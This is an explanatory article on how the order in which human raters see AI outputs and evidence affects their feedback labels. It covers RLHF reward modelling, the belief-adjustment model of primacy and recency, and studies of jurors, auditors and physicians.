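# Order effects in the evidence shown to human raters of AI outputs

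## How do raters produce feedback labels, and where does order enter?

An order effect is a change in judgement caused by the order in which a person sees the same material. Psychologists have studied order effects in jurors and in people forming an impression of a stranger, and survey researchers know that swapping two questions can change the answers. Order can also influence raters, the people who label, score or compare the outputs of AI systems. A rater reads an answer, and perhaps a rival answer or an argument for or against one of them, then records a score, category or choice, called a feedback label. Developers train and evaluate AI systems on large amounts of this feedback, so it matters whether showing the same outputs in a different order would have produced different labels.

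### From label to trained model

The best-known use of feedback labels is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which helped turn language models that only continued text into assistants that answer questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides RLHF into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human judgements of outputs and use them to train a separate reward model to predict which outputs raters prefer. Finally, the language model answers many prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Raters finish their work before this last step, in which the reward model replaces them and can score far more answers than people could read.

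The standard formula for the reward model is short. In the notation of Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, the model assigns a number r(x, y) to an answer y given a prompt x. The chance that a rater prefers y to another answer y′ is then

P(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z).

The function σ turns any difference in score into a probability. Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning, while a one-point lead raises the chance to 73% and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the raters' choices. The formula includes the prompt and the two answers but not which answer the rater read first, so any effect of order on the choices must end up either as noise or in the scores.

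The simplest feedback label is a single rating, for instance from 1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent), or a thumbs up or down in a chat window. More often, raters compare two answers to the same prompt because, as Lambert notes, telling a good answer from a bad one is much easier than writing a good one. The scale usually runs from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Some early projects used eight steps, with no option for a tie, and then reduced the result to a win or loss for training. A win means only that the rater preferred one answer to the other, and both may be wrong.

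A third form of label is the verdict on a debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge, here a person, decides between them. In training, the verdict would reward the winning side. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people each judged one debate about a detective story, with one language model accusing the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect. The debate had six turns. Judges had to stay on each turn for a minimum time and mark it as read before the next one appeared, and they could give a verdict only after the sixth. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) collected an answer from each human judge before the debate and another after it, each with a confidence score from 0 to 100. Comparing the two makes it easy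 to tell whether the debate changed the judge's answer.

Language models now supply much of this feedback. Lambert reports that these synthetic preferences perform about as well as human ones in academic work, yet leading developers still guard their human preference data as a competitive advantage.

### One rating task, from screen to label

NVIDIA's HelpSteer3-Preference, a public set of more than 40,000 comparisons, includes the instructions its raters followed. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recruited over 6,400 raters through two contractors.

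A rater sees a prompt, sometimes with an earlier conversation above it, and two responses from different models, labelled Response 1 and Response 2. The rater first checks whether to reject the task, for example because it contains someone's personal details or requires knowledge of events after July 2024. Otherwise, the rater scores each response on five scales, which the guidelines list in the order of correctness, clarity, complexity of language, wordiness and overall helpfulness. Each helpfulness score needs a written justification of 50 to 250 words that doesn't mention the other response. Raters may search the web but may not use a chatbot.

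The rater compares the two responses only at this point, using a scale from −3 (Response 1 is much better) to +3 (Response 2 is much better) with no zero. The rater must also justify the choice in a sentence or two.

Three to five people do the same task independently. The team keeps the three scores that lie closest together, drops the item if even those differ by more than two points, and rounds their average to a whole number. Suppose four raters choose −2, −1, −1 and +2. The +2 falls away, the rest average −1.33, and the final label is −1: Response 1 is slightly better. (Items that round to zero stay in the public data but play no part in training the reward model.)

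The raters arrived at that −1 after a sequence of steps. They probably read Response 1 before Response 2. They considered correctness before helpfulness, and they committed to a score for each response before choosing between them. They had also most likely just finished another task.

### Four places where order enters

Order can enter through the evidence shown within a single item. The clearest case is a debate, where the judge reads the arguments one after another and one side has to go first. Many rating tasks also show other material alongside the output. The rating platform described in *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026) shows raters a search query and the candidate responses, along with reference notes and a model-written analysis of what the user wanted. Raters who read the analysis before the responses already have an idea of what a good response should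 contain. Order can matter even within a single answer. Lambert lists "prefix bias", in which the beginning of an answer has an outsized influence on the preference, among the common faults of preference data.

When raters compare two responses, one has to be on the left, on top, or numbered 1. A rater who tends to favour a response because of its place has a position bias. If the project always puts the same model's output in the favoured place, this bias inflates that model's win rate.

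The order of the questions about an item may affect raters' answers. On the search platform, raters score each response for factual grounding, safety and format before comparing the responses overall. A rater who has just marked a response down for a factual error still has that error fresh in mind when making the overall comparison. If the overall comparison came first, fluent prose might count for more.

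Order can enter through the sequence of items in a session, because raters work through queues. In *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017) reanalysed scores that crowdworkers had given to machine translations, in batches of 100 and on a 100-point sliding scale. A translation's score tended slightly towards the score the same worker had given the previous translation.

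Order effects can go in either direction. Primacy means that earlier material has more influence on the final judgement, and recency means that later material does. *Learning about causal relations that change over time* (Rottman and Zhang, 2025) gives the textbook example of primacy: people think better of someone when they hear about the person's good traits before the bad ones than when they hear about the bad ones first. Experiments have produced both patterns, and the belief-adjustment model, a psychological theory of how people revise an opinion as evidence comes in, predicts when to expect each.

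A contrast effect moves a rater's judgement of an item away from the previous item, and an assimilation effect moves it closer. *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2024) gives everyday examples: a very tall person makes the others in the room seem shorter, while an unethical politician makes other politicians seem less ethical too. If a middling chatbot answer follows a dreadful one, contrast raises its score and assimilation lowers it. The translation scores showed assimilation. One annotator for *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) reported the opposite, saying that after several highly subjective texts in a row, the next ones seemed more objective and got lower subjectivity scores. That is one person's impression, but Mathur and colleagues found a similar pattern in two other labelling tasks, where workers tended to avoid repeating their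 previous answer. Contrast would explain this, but so would the gambler's fallacy, the feeling that a "true" must be due after a run of "false".

Anchoring is the pull of an initial value or verdict on a later judgement. It overlaps with primacy, since an anchor comes early, and with assimilation, since the previous score can serve as the anchor. It differs from both in that an anchor can affect the judgement even when it is not evidence about the item. For example, a rater who would have given an answer 3 out of 5 might give it 4 because the screen already displayed a suggested 4, even though the rater has learned nothing new about the answer.

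### Measuring an order effect

Researchers measure an order effect by splitting people at random into two groups, showing both groups the same material in opposite orders, and comparing their answers. Rottman and Zhang describe the usual version in research on causal learning. In one half of the session, the evidence suggests that a cause produces an effect, and in the other half, it suggests that the cause prevents the effect. The two halves cancel out, so a participant who weighed everything equally would end at zero. If people who saw the positive half first end above zero, they gave more weight to the early evidence.

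In an invented example, a chatbot tells a user that a certain houseplant is safe for cats. The answer comes with a note from a vet who agrees and a note from a poison database that casts doubt on it. Two hundred raters must say whether the answer is accurate.

| Order of the notes | Raters | "Accurate" | "Not accurate" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support, then doubt | 100 | 48 | 52 |
| Doubt, then support | 100 | 62 | 38 |

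The order effect is 62% − 48% = 14 percentage points. More raters accepted the answer when the supporting note came last, so this is a recency effect. If the two percentages were swapped, it would be a primacy effect of the same size.

Some of that gap could be luck, because two groups of 100 will rarely give identical results even if order makes no difference. The standard error of the difference is √(0.48 × 0.52/100 + 0.62 × 0.38/100), or about 7 points, so the 95% confidence interval is roughly 0 to 28 points. That makes 100 raters per order barely enough to detect an effect this large. With 1,000 per order and the same percentages, the interval would shrink to about 10 to 18 points.

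The 14-point difference is also a net figure. It could mean that 14 raters in every 100 follow whichever note comes last and the order doesn't affect the rest, or that 20 follow the last note and 6 follow the first. The comparison cannot distinguish these cases. Likewise, a difference of zero could mean that order affects two groups of raters in opposite directions and the effects cancel out.

Real differences can be much smaller than the invented one. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned crowdworkers to several versions of a task about tweets. Two versions differed only in whether the hate speech question came before or after the offensive language question. Workers found hate speech in 29.6% of cases when that question came first and in 28.2% when it came second, while the figures for offensive language hardly changed (58.5% and 58.8%). In *Large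 Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026), human participants showed no significant order effect in either of two conditions.

A single label cannot show whether the order of the notes affected it. A rater from the second row of the table who answered "accurate" might have said so in either order, or the vet's note might have swayed her because she read it last. To tell which, we would need to know how she would have answered in the other order. Asking her again with the notes reversed does not tell us, because she has now read both notes and may remember what she said. People also change their answers when the order stays the same, so a different answer after a reversal is weak evidence that order caused the change. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports that one rater scored the same exchange, a user's "Hello" and a polite greeting in return, at 10,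 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions.

An analyst usually cannot recover the effect from the finished dataset either. According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, preference datasets typically hold the prompts, responses and choices, often with a timestamp and sometimes with a code for the rater. The datasets usually omit what the rater had seen earlier and how long the rater had been working.

Adding raters reduces order bias only if they see the material in different orders. The translation workers all went through a given batch in the same sequence, and Mathur and colleagues found that the bias remained even after averaging fifteen workers' scores. If every rater in the houseplant example read the doubtful note first, there would be no group with a different order to compare them with. The raters would tend to err in the same direction, and a quality check that rewards agreement, like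 the one in HelpSteer3-Preference, would give no grounds for rejecting their labels.

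## When does the first piece of evidence weigh most, and when the last?

In *Forming Impressions of Personality* (1946), the psychologist Solomon Asch reported reading the same six adjectives about a stranger to two groups of students. One group heard "intelligent, industrious, impulsive, critical, stubborn, envious", and the other heard the list in reverse. The first group tended to picture an able person with some shortcomings, while the second pictured someone whose problems got in the way of his abilities. Rottman and Zhang give a textbook example of primacy that is based partly on this experiment.

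In *Recency and Primacy in Persuasion as a Function of the Timing of Speeches and Measurements*, Norman Miller and Donald Campbell (1959) found both primacy and recency effects using the transcript of one damages trial. They rearranged it to present one side's case in a single block, followed by the other side's. The side presented last had the advantage when a week passed between the blocks and people gave their opinion right after the second. The side presented first had the advantage when the blocks came back to back and people gave their opinion a week later. Forgetting can explain the advantage of going last, since the first case had faded by then and the second was fresh.

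Forgetting is a poor explanation for most order effects in rating, because a rater usually reads everything within minutes. Hastie and Park found that when people judge evidence as it comes in, the order effect doesn't correlate with what they later remember. Studies of how people learn about causes have found order effects in both directions. *Primacy in causal strength judgments* describes an experiment by López and colleagues in which people learned which symptoms predicted a disease, and the later cases had more influence. When Yates and Curley (1986) asked people to judge how closely two things went together, the earlier cases had more influence.

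### The belief-adjustment model

Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn tried to bring these results under one theory in *Order Effects in Belief Updating* (1992). Their belief-adjustment model treats a belief as a number between 0 (certainly false) and 1 (certainly true). Each new piece of evidence moves the number:

Sₖ = Sₖ₋₁ + wₖ[s(xₖ) − R]

Sₖ₋₁ is the person's belief before they see the k-th piece of evidence, and Sₖ is their belief afterwards. The old belief is the anchor, and the rest of the formula is the adjustment. s(xₖ) is the value the person gives to the new piece, R is the reference point they compare it to, and wₖ is the weight they put on the difference.

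The model allows for two ways of encoding evidence, which Hogarth and Einhorn called evaluation and estimation. In evaluation, people treat each piece as counting for or against a claim, so s(xₖ) runs from −1 to +1 and R is 0. In estimation, they treat each piece as pointing to a level on the scale, so s(xₖ) runs from 0 to 1 and R is the current belief. A rater deciding whether an answer is true will probably use evaluation, while a rater forming an impression of how good it is may use estimation. The same evidence can move belief in opposite directions under the two encodings. If a rater is already 90% sure that an answer is accurate, a source that makes it look 70% likely counts as mild support under evaluation but lowers the rater's belief under estimation.

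The weight wₖ follows a contrast rule:

- for negative evidence, where s(xₖ) is below R, wₖ = αSₖ₋₁
- for positive evidence, where s(xₖ) is above R, wₖ = β(1 − Sₖ₋₁)

α and β, each between 0 and 1, measure a person's sensitivity to negative and positive evidence, respectively. Someone with α = 0 ignores negative evidence. According to Adelman, Bresnick and colleagues in *Information Order Effects on Expert Judgment*, the same disconfirming information has a greater impact when the anchor, or current belief, is larger. With R = 0 and α = 1, for example, evidence worth −0.5 lowers a belief of 0.9 by 0.45 but a belief of 0.2 by only 0.1. Ibrahim and Shehata (1993), in *INFORMATION SEQUENCE, RESPONSE MODE AND ASSET VALUATION JUDGMENT*, describe this as a contrast or surprise effect.

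### Why step-by-step judgement favours the last piece

Suppose a rater starts undecided, at 0.5, and then sees one piece of evidence worth +0.5 and one worth −0.5. The rater uses the first encoding (R = 0) and has full sensitivity (α = β = 1).

| Order | Start | After the first piece | After the second piece |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, then negative | 0.5 | 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 | 0.75 − 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375 |
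| Negative, then positive | 0.5 | 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.625 |

The two pieces are equally strong, but the rater ends up leaning towards whichever came last. In both orders, the first piece moves the belief by 0.25. The second moves it further, by 0.375, because the belief then has more room to fall or rise.

A little algebra shows that the numbers in this example are nothing special. Call the strength of the positive piece p and that of the negative piece n. If S is the starting belief, positive first ends at (1 − αn)[S + βp(1 − S)]. Negative first ends at (1 − αn)S + βp[1 − (1 − αn)S]. Subtracting one from the other leaves

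gap = αβpn

which is 0.25 in the example. The starting belief has dropped out, so it makes no difference to the gap whether the rater began as a sceptic or a believer. The gap can't be negative either, which means that this version of the model always gives recency when a positive and a negative piece arrive one at a time and sensitivity stays constant. Halving both sensitivities cuts the gap to a quarter.

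All of this recency comes from the contrast rule. If wₖ were a fixed number, the adjustments would add up to the same total in any order. The effect also vanishes when both pieces of evidence point the same way. A belief of 0.5 followed by evidence of +0.2 and +0.6 reaches 0.84 in either order, because each positive piece closes a fixed share of the remaining distance to 1. Ibrahim and Shehata predict strong recency when people valuing assets receive conflicting information, and no order effect when the information is consistent.

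The second encoding produces recency effects under more conditions. Suppose two pieces of evidence both favour the claim, one pointing to 0.9 and the other to 0.6, and belief again starts at 0.5 with full sensitivity. If the stronger piece comes first, belief rises to 0.70 and then falls to 0.63, because 0.6 is now below the reference point. If the weaker piece comes first, belief rises to 0.55 and then to about 0.71. An argument in favour of a claim can therefore reduce belief in it if a stronger argument came before.

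Primacy can appear even in step-by-step judgement if people grow tired or bored. In the table's example, if the rater has full sensitivity to the first piece but only a quarter of that for the second, they end at about 0.66 when the positive piece comes first and about 0.34 when the negative piece does, so the first piece has more influence. In this example, recency changes to primacy when sensitivity to the second piece drops below two-thirds of the full level.

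### When there is only one judgement at the end

Hogarth and Einhorn gave a different formula for people who take in all the evidence before they revise their belief:

Sₖ = S₀ + wₖ[s(x₁, …, xₖ) − R]

Here S₀ is the starting belief, and s(x₁, …, xₖ) is a single overall value for the evidence, perhaps a weighted average, that the person compares with S₀. The person adjusts their belief only once. If they already hold a starting belief and weigh every piece of evidence equally, order makes no difference, because the average is the same in any sequence.

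Primacy arises when the first piece of evidence supplies the starting belief. Someone with no opinion on an obscure claim may take one from the first thing they read, and all the later pieces are then combined into a single adjustment. Suppose one note makes an answer look 80% likely to be accurate and another makes it look 20% likely. The reader takes the first note as the anchor, uses the second encoding and has a sensitivity of one-half. Reading the favourable note first gives 0.8 + 0.4 × (0.2 − 0.8) = 0.56. Reading the unfavourable note first gives 0.2 + 0.4 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.44, which is 12 percentage points lower.

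The formula produces primacy only if the reader is reluctant to move away from the anchor. With full sensitivity, the same calculation gives 0.32 and 0.68, which is recency again. In this example, primacy changes to recency at a sensitivity of 0.625.

A person who only has to answer at the end may still revise their belief privately after each piece of evidence. Hogarth and Einhorn expected this in complex tasks. Qiao and Lagnado, in *Speak Last and Step-by-Step*, explain that holding many complicated items in memory and combining them all at the end is hard, so people adjust as they go instead and rely on the most recent ones.

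### What the model predicts

These are the predictions for a mixture of positive and negative evidence.

| Task | Length of series | Step-by-step response | End-of-sequence response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Short | Recency | Primacy |
| Simple | Long | Pull towards primacy | Pull towards primacy |
| Complex | Short | Recency | Recency |
| Complex | Long | Pull towards primacy | Pull towards primacy |

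Hogarth and Einhorn counted a series of up to about 12 pieces of evidence as short and one of 17 or more as long. A task is complex if each piece contains a lot of information or the person doesn't know the subject well. The "pull towards primacy" comes from falling sensitivity to new evidence, as with the tired rater above, and it may weaken recency without reversing it.

Most material raters see would count as short. In the houseplant example, raters read two brief notes and then gave one label, so the model would predict primacy, the opposite of the example's invented result. If the project had asked for a label after each note, the model would predict recency. A debate of six long turns with a verdict at the end belongs in the third row, so the model would predict an advantage for whoever speaks last.

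### How well the predictions hold up

Tubbs, Gaeth and colleagues (1993), in *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence*, directly compared the two kinds of evidence. In some experiments different people saw different orders, and in others the same people saw both. Inconsistent evidence produced recency, which grew as the two pieces differed more in value. Recency remained significant after the team trained participants to understand the task as fully as possible and to assess each piece better.

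One of their results went against the theory. The size of the recency effect depended mainly on the difference in value between the two pieces, whether or not they pointed the same way. With R = 0, two positive pieces should show no order effect, however much they differ in strength. The result looks more like the second encoding, in which a weak supporting argument counts as negative evidence when it follows a strong one, even though Hogarth and Einhorn expected the first encoding in evaluation tasks like these.

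Practice doesn't seem to prevent order effects much better than instruction does. In the three experiments in *Learning from examples does not prevent order effects in belief revision* (2010), participants classified planes as hostile or commercial from two clues shown one after the other, the plane's route and its identification signal. They learned over a series of trials how often each clue went with each kind of plane, with feedback on their answers. Order effects persisted, and the results generally matched the model. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) also describes recency, citing work by Schreiner and colleagues in which people judging a sequence often put disproportionate weight on the latest outcome.

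Trueblood and Busemeyer (2010) collected enough data to test the size of the effect as well as its direction. Their 291 students read invented cases of robbery, larceny or burglary and rated the probability of guilt before any evidence, after one side's case, and after both. The average rating began at 0.459. It rose to 0.651 after a weak prosecution case and 0.805 after a strong one, or fell to 0.390 after a weak defence and 0.278 after a strong one.

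| Prosecution / defence | Final rating, prosecution first | Final rating, defence first | Observed gap | Gap from αβpn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak / weak | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Weak / strong | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Strong / weak | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Strong / strong | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.15 | 0.25 |

The last column applies the formula above to the ratings that students gave after hearing only one side. A strong prosecution case, for example, closed 64% of the distance between the starting belief and certainty, and a strong defence removed 39% of the starting belief. Multiplying the two gives 0.25. The formula predicts the right direction in all four rows and comes very close in one. But it predicts a gap almost five times as large for two strong cases as for two weak ones, and the observed gap was only about 50% larger.

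Trueblood and Busemeyer fitted the second encoding to the data, and it did worse on the strong pair, predicting a gap of 0.32. It also predicted that, after a strong prosecution case, guilt would look slightly more likely following a strong defence than a weak one. The students judged guilt less likely after the strong defence. The contrast rule seems to exaggerate how far belief rebounds. Trueblood and Busemeyer proposed a replacement based on quantum probability, in which people look at the case first from one side's viewpoint and then from the other's, and the order of the viewpoints changes the result. It had the same number of adjustable values as the older model, but its typical error was about 2 percentage points rather than 8.

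### Doctors, auditors and tax advisers

Specialists, who provide many feedback labels, can also show order effects, as students do on unfamiliar tasks. Bergus, Chapman and colleagues (1998) told 315 physicians about a woman's health complaint and asked how likely she was to have an infection. The average estimate began at 67%. Physicians who then read her history and examination raised it to 78%, and lowered it to 51% after seeing the laboratory results. Those who saw the laboratory results first lowered it to 44%, and raised it to 59% after reading the history and examination. The final estimate was 8 percentage points higher when the findings suggesting an infection came last.

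Accountants have studied the model more than any other profession, perhaps because an audit consists largely of checking one piece of evidence after another. *Recency Effects in the Auditor's Belief-Revision Process* (1990) was an early application of the model to auditing, and used a version that Hogarth and Einhorn had circulated before publication. In *The Effects of Time Pressure on Belief Revision in Accounting*, Pietsch and Messier (2017) reviewed later studies in financial accounting, auditing and tax. They concluded that these studies generally confirm recency, but that several factors missing from the model can reduce or remove the effect.

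Pietsch and Messier report that Trotman and Wright, in 2000, and Kahle, Pinsker and Pennington, in the review *Belief Revision in Accounting* (2005), saw little point in more experiments on order unless researchers added conditions that matter in real accounting work. Their examples were accountability, having to justify oneself, experience and time pressure. These conditions matter in rating work too. The HelpSteer3-Preference raters had to write a justification for every score, and almost none of the laboratory evidence described here comes from people who had to do that. In 2017, Pietsch and Messier could find no study of how time pressure changes order effects in auditing. They expected moderate pressure to sharpen attention and severe pressure to make people skip relevant evidence.

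Pei, Reckers and Wyndelts, in *Tax Professionals Belief Revision*, asked tax professionals about ambiguous tax treatments and varied both the order of the information and what the client wanted. Order affected the beliefs of experienced professionals, but the client's wishes did not. The reverse was true of inexperienced professionals. Experience may have taught the first group to disregard the client and concentrate on the evidence, which made them susceptible to its order. A project that replaces crowdworkers with specialists might therefore swap one bias for another.

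### The order of evidence in court

Courts differ on who speaks last. Qiao and Lagnado point out that UK procedural rules allow the defendant to make final representations before the verdict, while in US federal trials the prosecution argues, the defence responds, and the prosecution can then rebut.

Experiments with mock jurors have not settled whether the first or the last evidence weighs more. Some early ones found primacy, where the first evidence weighs more. In a 1982 study by D. C. Pennington, participants were more likely to convict when incriminating testimony came first, and Wells and colleagues (1985) found more acquittals when the defence presented its case early. Anderson (1959) had found recency, where the last evidence weighs more, when people gave a new judgement after each piece of evidence. Later researchers repeated that finding with alibis, eyewitnesses, DNA and shoe prints.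 Costabile and Klein (2005) got more guilty verdicts when they moved one critical piece of incriminating evidence from the first witness to the last.

Qiao and Lagnado suspected that response mode might account for the disagreement. They wrote a case with four pieces of evidence for each side, loosely based on that of Sally Clark, an English mother wrongly convicted of killing her two sons. In their first study, 159 people saw either the defence or the prosecution evidence first. Some rated the probability of guilt after every piece, and the others only after each set of four.

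Among those who responded after every piece, the final rating averaged 67% when the prosecution came last and 48% when the defence did. The gap carried over into their verdicts of guilty or not guilty. Among those who responded after each set, order had no significant effect on either the ratings or the verdicts. The model predicts recency in both groups, because a legal case is a complex task, so these results match only half of its prediction.

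A second study, with 93 people in the analysis, mixed the two formats. Participants judged the first side's evidence piece by piece, then saw the other side's all at once. If recency came from dealing with the latest evidence one piece at a time, it should disappear here. The final ratings were 61% with the prosecution last and 55% with the defence last, which was not a statistically significant difference. This fits the prediction, but the 95% confidence interval calculated from the reported statistics runs from roughly −4 to +15 points, so the study could have missed a moderate recency effect.

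Qiao and Lagnado offer Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie's "story model" as a possible explanation. In this model, jurors who judge all the evidence together build a coherent story of what happened, and they can fit facts into it in almost any order. But Pennington and Hastie found that jurors' decisions changed when the evidence followed the sequence of events instead of being grouped by legal issue. A summary that jumps between topics could therefore influence a rater even if neither side consistently comes last.

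At every stage of the first study, participants also gave a verdict and estimated how likely the evidence would be if the defendant were guilty and if she were innocent. The piece-by-piece group answered these questions eight times and the other group twice, so the extra questions may have caused some of the recency by drawing attention to each new item. Whether the recency came from the timing or the extra questions hardly matters for a rating project, because raters who give a running score will usually have to answer extra questions too.

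*Evaluating the validity of testimony* describes an experiment in which students playing jurors gave a tentative verdict partway through, and that verdict affected their final one. A rater who records an opinion early may feel committed to it, which would weaken the recency effect. The belief-adjustment formula has no term for this commitment, because it includes a person's current belief but not whether they have stated it.

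### Confidence and other missing pieces

Hogarth and Einhorn's formula treats two people alike if both think a claim is 70% likely, even if one has read about it for an hour and the other is going on a hunch. Morton (1993), in *Order effects in auditors' internal control judgments*, proposed that confidence determines the direction of an order effect. In this account, confident people cling to their first conclusion, which gives primacy, while unsure people react strongly to anything that contrasts with what came before, which gives recency. Morton added confidence to the formula and tested it on 50 auditing students and 85 experienced auditors from two large accounting firms.

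Participants read about a fictional client's internal controls, the checks a company uses to catch errors in its accounts, and estimated how likely the controls were to prevent or detect a serious misstatement. Half of the information was favourable and half unfavourable, and either half could come first. Morton varied confidence indirectly, through the participants' experience and the amount of information they received. The predictions held for the students but not for the auditors. When experienced auditors showed an order effect, it was recency. If experience makes people more confident, Morton's theory predicts the most primacy among the auditors. Confidence may still matter for novices, and many crowdworkers are novices when they start a new kind of task.

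Another objection is that the step-by-step formula keeps nothing of the earlier evidence except the current belief, which serves as the anchor. Two raters who both hold a belief of 0.6 and then read the same note should therefore reach the same new belief, however they arrived at 0.6. Sarnoff, an economist who studied how people respond to signals that arrive over time, found that this doesn't hold. Participants processed the signals in aggregate, so earlier signals kept influencing their judgments in addition to the belief those signals had produced. This resembles the end-of-sequence formula, but participants did it while information was still arriving.

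The belief-adjustment model is hard to refute after the fact because some version of it will fit almost any result. *Adaptation to recent outcomes attenuates the lasting effect of initial experience* considers whether the model could explain the choices of participants who inflated virtual balloons for a reward that they would lose if the balloon burst. The participants could have used either encoding, or both. They probably judged step by step, since every pump was a decision, but they might also have relied on an overall impression or switched between the two. Each combination of encoding and way of judging can lead to a different prediction. A researcher who wants to test the model on raters therefore has to decide in advance which row of the predictions table applies to the task and which encoding the question encourages.

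## Is it always a mistake for order to change a judgement?

An order effect is a mistake only if the judgement should have been the same in both orders. The usual standard for deciding this is Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a belief when evidence arrives. The rule is simplest in terms of odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. Each piece of evidence has a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of that evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Multiplying the old odds by the likelihood ratio gives the new odds.

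In the houseplant example, suppose a rater starts with even odds, the vet's supporting note has a likelihood ratio of 3, and the database's doubtful note has a likelihood ratio of 1/2. Reading the vet first gives odds of 1 × 3 × 1/2 = 1.5, and reading the database first gives odds of 1 × 1/2 × 3 = 1.5. In both cases, the probability is 1.5/2.5, or 0.6.

This holds even when evidence overlaps. Suppose two supporting notes copy the same website, so their combined likelihood ratio is 3 instead of 9. Whichever note the rater reads first multiplies the odds by 3, and the other leaves them unchanged, so the rater reaches the same final belief in either order.

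A rater can pass this test and still judge badly. Someone who takes the square root of every likelihood ratio ends the houseplant example at about 0.55 in both orders, but updates too little on the evidence. Benjamin (2018), in *Errors in Probabilistic Reasoning and Judgment Biases*, averaged estimates from experiments with sequential evidence and found that people in effect raised the likelihood ratio to the power of 0.53, close to a square root, where Bayes' rule requires 1. So the absence of an order effect is weak evidence that raters weigh the material well.

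Bayes' rule also assumes that the rater can put a likelihood ratio on each piece of evidence, which is a strong assumption. *Pseudo-Bayesian updating* sets out rules for vaguer information, of the form "this is at least as likely as that". Under those rules, order must not affect the result when the pieces of information neither reinforce nor contradict each other. Two notes that disagree about a houseplant do contradict each other, so the case against order effects is weaker when evidence is this vague.

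### When order carries information

Order can properly affect a judgement if someone chose it for a reason. Suppose the person who compiled the houseplant notes puts the vet first in 80% of cases where the claim is true and in 40% of cases where it is false. Seeing the vet first is then evidence for the claim, with a likelihood ratio of 2, and seeing the database first is evidence against it, with a ratio of 0.2/0.6, or 1/3. A perfect Bayesian would multiply the earlier odds of 1.5 by these ratios and reach a probability of 75% with the vet first and 33% with the database first, an order effect of 42 points.

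A random order removes this justification, because a coin toss puts the vet first half the time whether or not the claim is true. But this only applies if the rater knows the order is random. People who use search engines have learned that the first result is usually there for a reason, and they may assume the same about Response 1. If the instructions don't explain that the order is random, their labels will be biased even though their reasoning may be sound.

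Order can also matter because the facts change. A rater checking who runs a company should trust this year's article over one from five years ago. The rater should go by the publication dates rather than the reading order, because if the project shuffles the articles, the last one shown is no more likely than the others to be the newest. In a conversation, however, the order of the messages is part of the item. When a user asks for a long answer and two messages later asks for a short one, the second request replaces the first, and shuffling the messages would lose that meaning.

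Later evidence may also change what earlier evidence means. Suppose the rater learns that the vet works for a company that sells the plant, and that this cuts the likelihood ratio of the vet's note from 3 to 1.2. A rater who learns this at the end has to revise an earlier judgement, while one who learns it at the start can discount the note when reading it. Both should finish with odds of 1.2 × 1/2 = 0.6, so different final labels would still be a mistake. The rater who learns it last is more likely to make that mistake, especially if the screen no longer shows the note.

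Some material can't be reversed. A rebuttal makes little sense before the argument it answers, and a debater who goes second will write something different from one who goes first. A project can randomize which side opens a debate, but the arguments will differ depending on who opens. If the verdicts also differ, the judges may have responded correctly to what they read.

### Why older evidence can fade

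None of these justifications applies to a rater who reads self-contained notes about a fixed fact in an order they know is random. Recency in that case may instead come from base-rate neglect, the tendency to give too little weight to what one believed before new information arrived.

Benjamin describes a well-known test of it. In a city, 85% of the cabs are blue and 15% are green. A witness who identifies the colour correctly 80% of the time says that the cab in an accident was green. The probability that it was green is only 41%, because there are so many blue cabs that the witness could mistake for green ones. When Bar-Hillel put this problem to high school graduates in 1980, about 10% came close to the right answer. The most common answer was 80%, which ignores the proportions of cabs.

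When evidence arrives in sequence, the belief after one item is the starting belief for the next. People who underweight their starting belief therefore discount the oldest evidence again at every step. The pattern is easiest to see with the logarithm of the odds, because multiplying odds becomes adding log-odds:

new log-odds = d × old log-odds + log(likelihood ratio)

Under Bayes' rule, d is 1. If d is 0.9, the last of eight items has full weight, the seventh has a weight of 0.9, and the first has a weight of 0.9⁷, or about 0.48. The average estimate of d in Benjamin's review was 0.88, which would give the first item a weight of about 0.41. But estimates from individual papers ranged from 0.51 to 1.88.

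With two items, the effect is small. At d = 0.9, the houseplant rater ends at 57% after reading the vet first and 62% after reading the vet last. The effect grows quickly with longer sequences. Given four supporting items with a likelihood ratio of 2 each and four opposing items with a ratio of 1/2 each, a Bayesian ends at 50% in any order, but a rater with d = 0.9 ends at 31% if the supporting items come first and 69% if they come last.

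Asking for another judgement may be enough to make people give earlier evidence less weight. Benjamin reports an experiment from 1977 in which Troutman and Shanteau asked people which of two boxes some beads had come from. After two beads, participants gave one of the boxes an average probability of 69.9%. The experimenter then drew a sample containing no beads and asked again, and the average fell to 66.9%. If raters behave the same way, early evidence will count for less each time a project asks them for a running score.

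*The effects of base rate neglect on sequential belief updating* (Ashinoff, Buck and colleagues, 2022) tested whether base-rate neglect and recency go together. Participants knew that a hidden box contained mostly blue or mostly green beads, in a ratio of 51:49, 60:40 or 90:10. They saw eight beads one at a time and estimated the probability of each box before the first bead and after each one. The sequences came in pairs that showed the same beads in opposite orders. The hidden box never changed during a round, and accurate answers earned more money.

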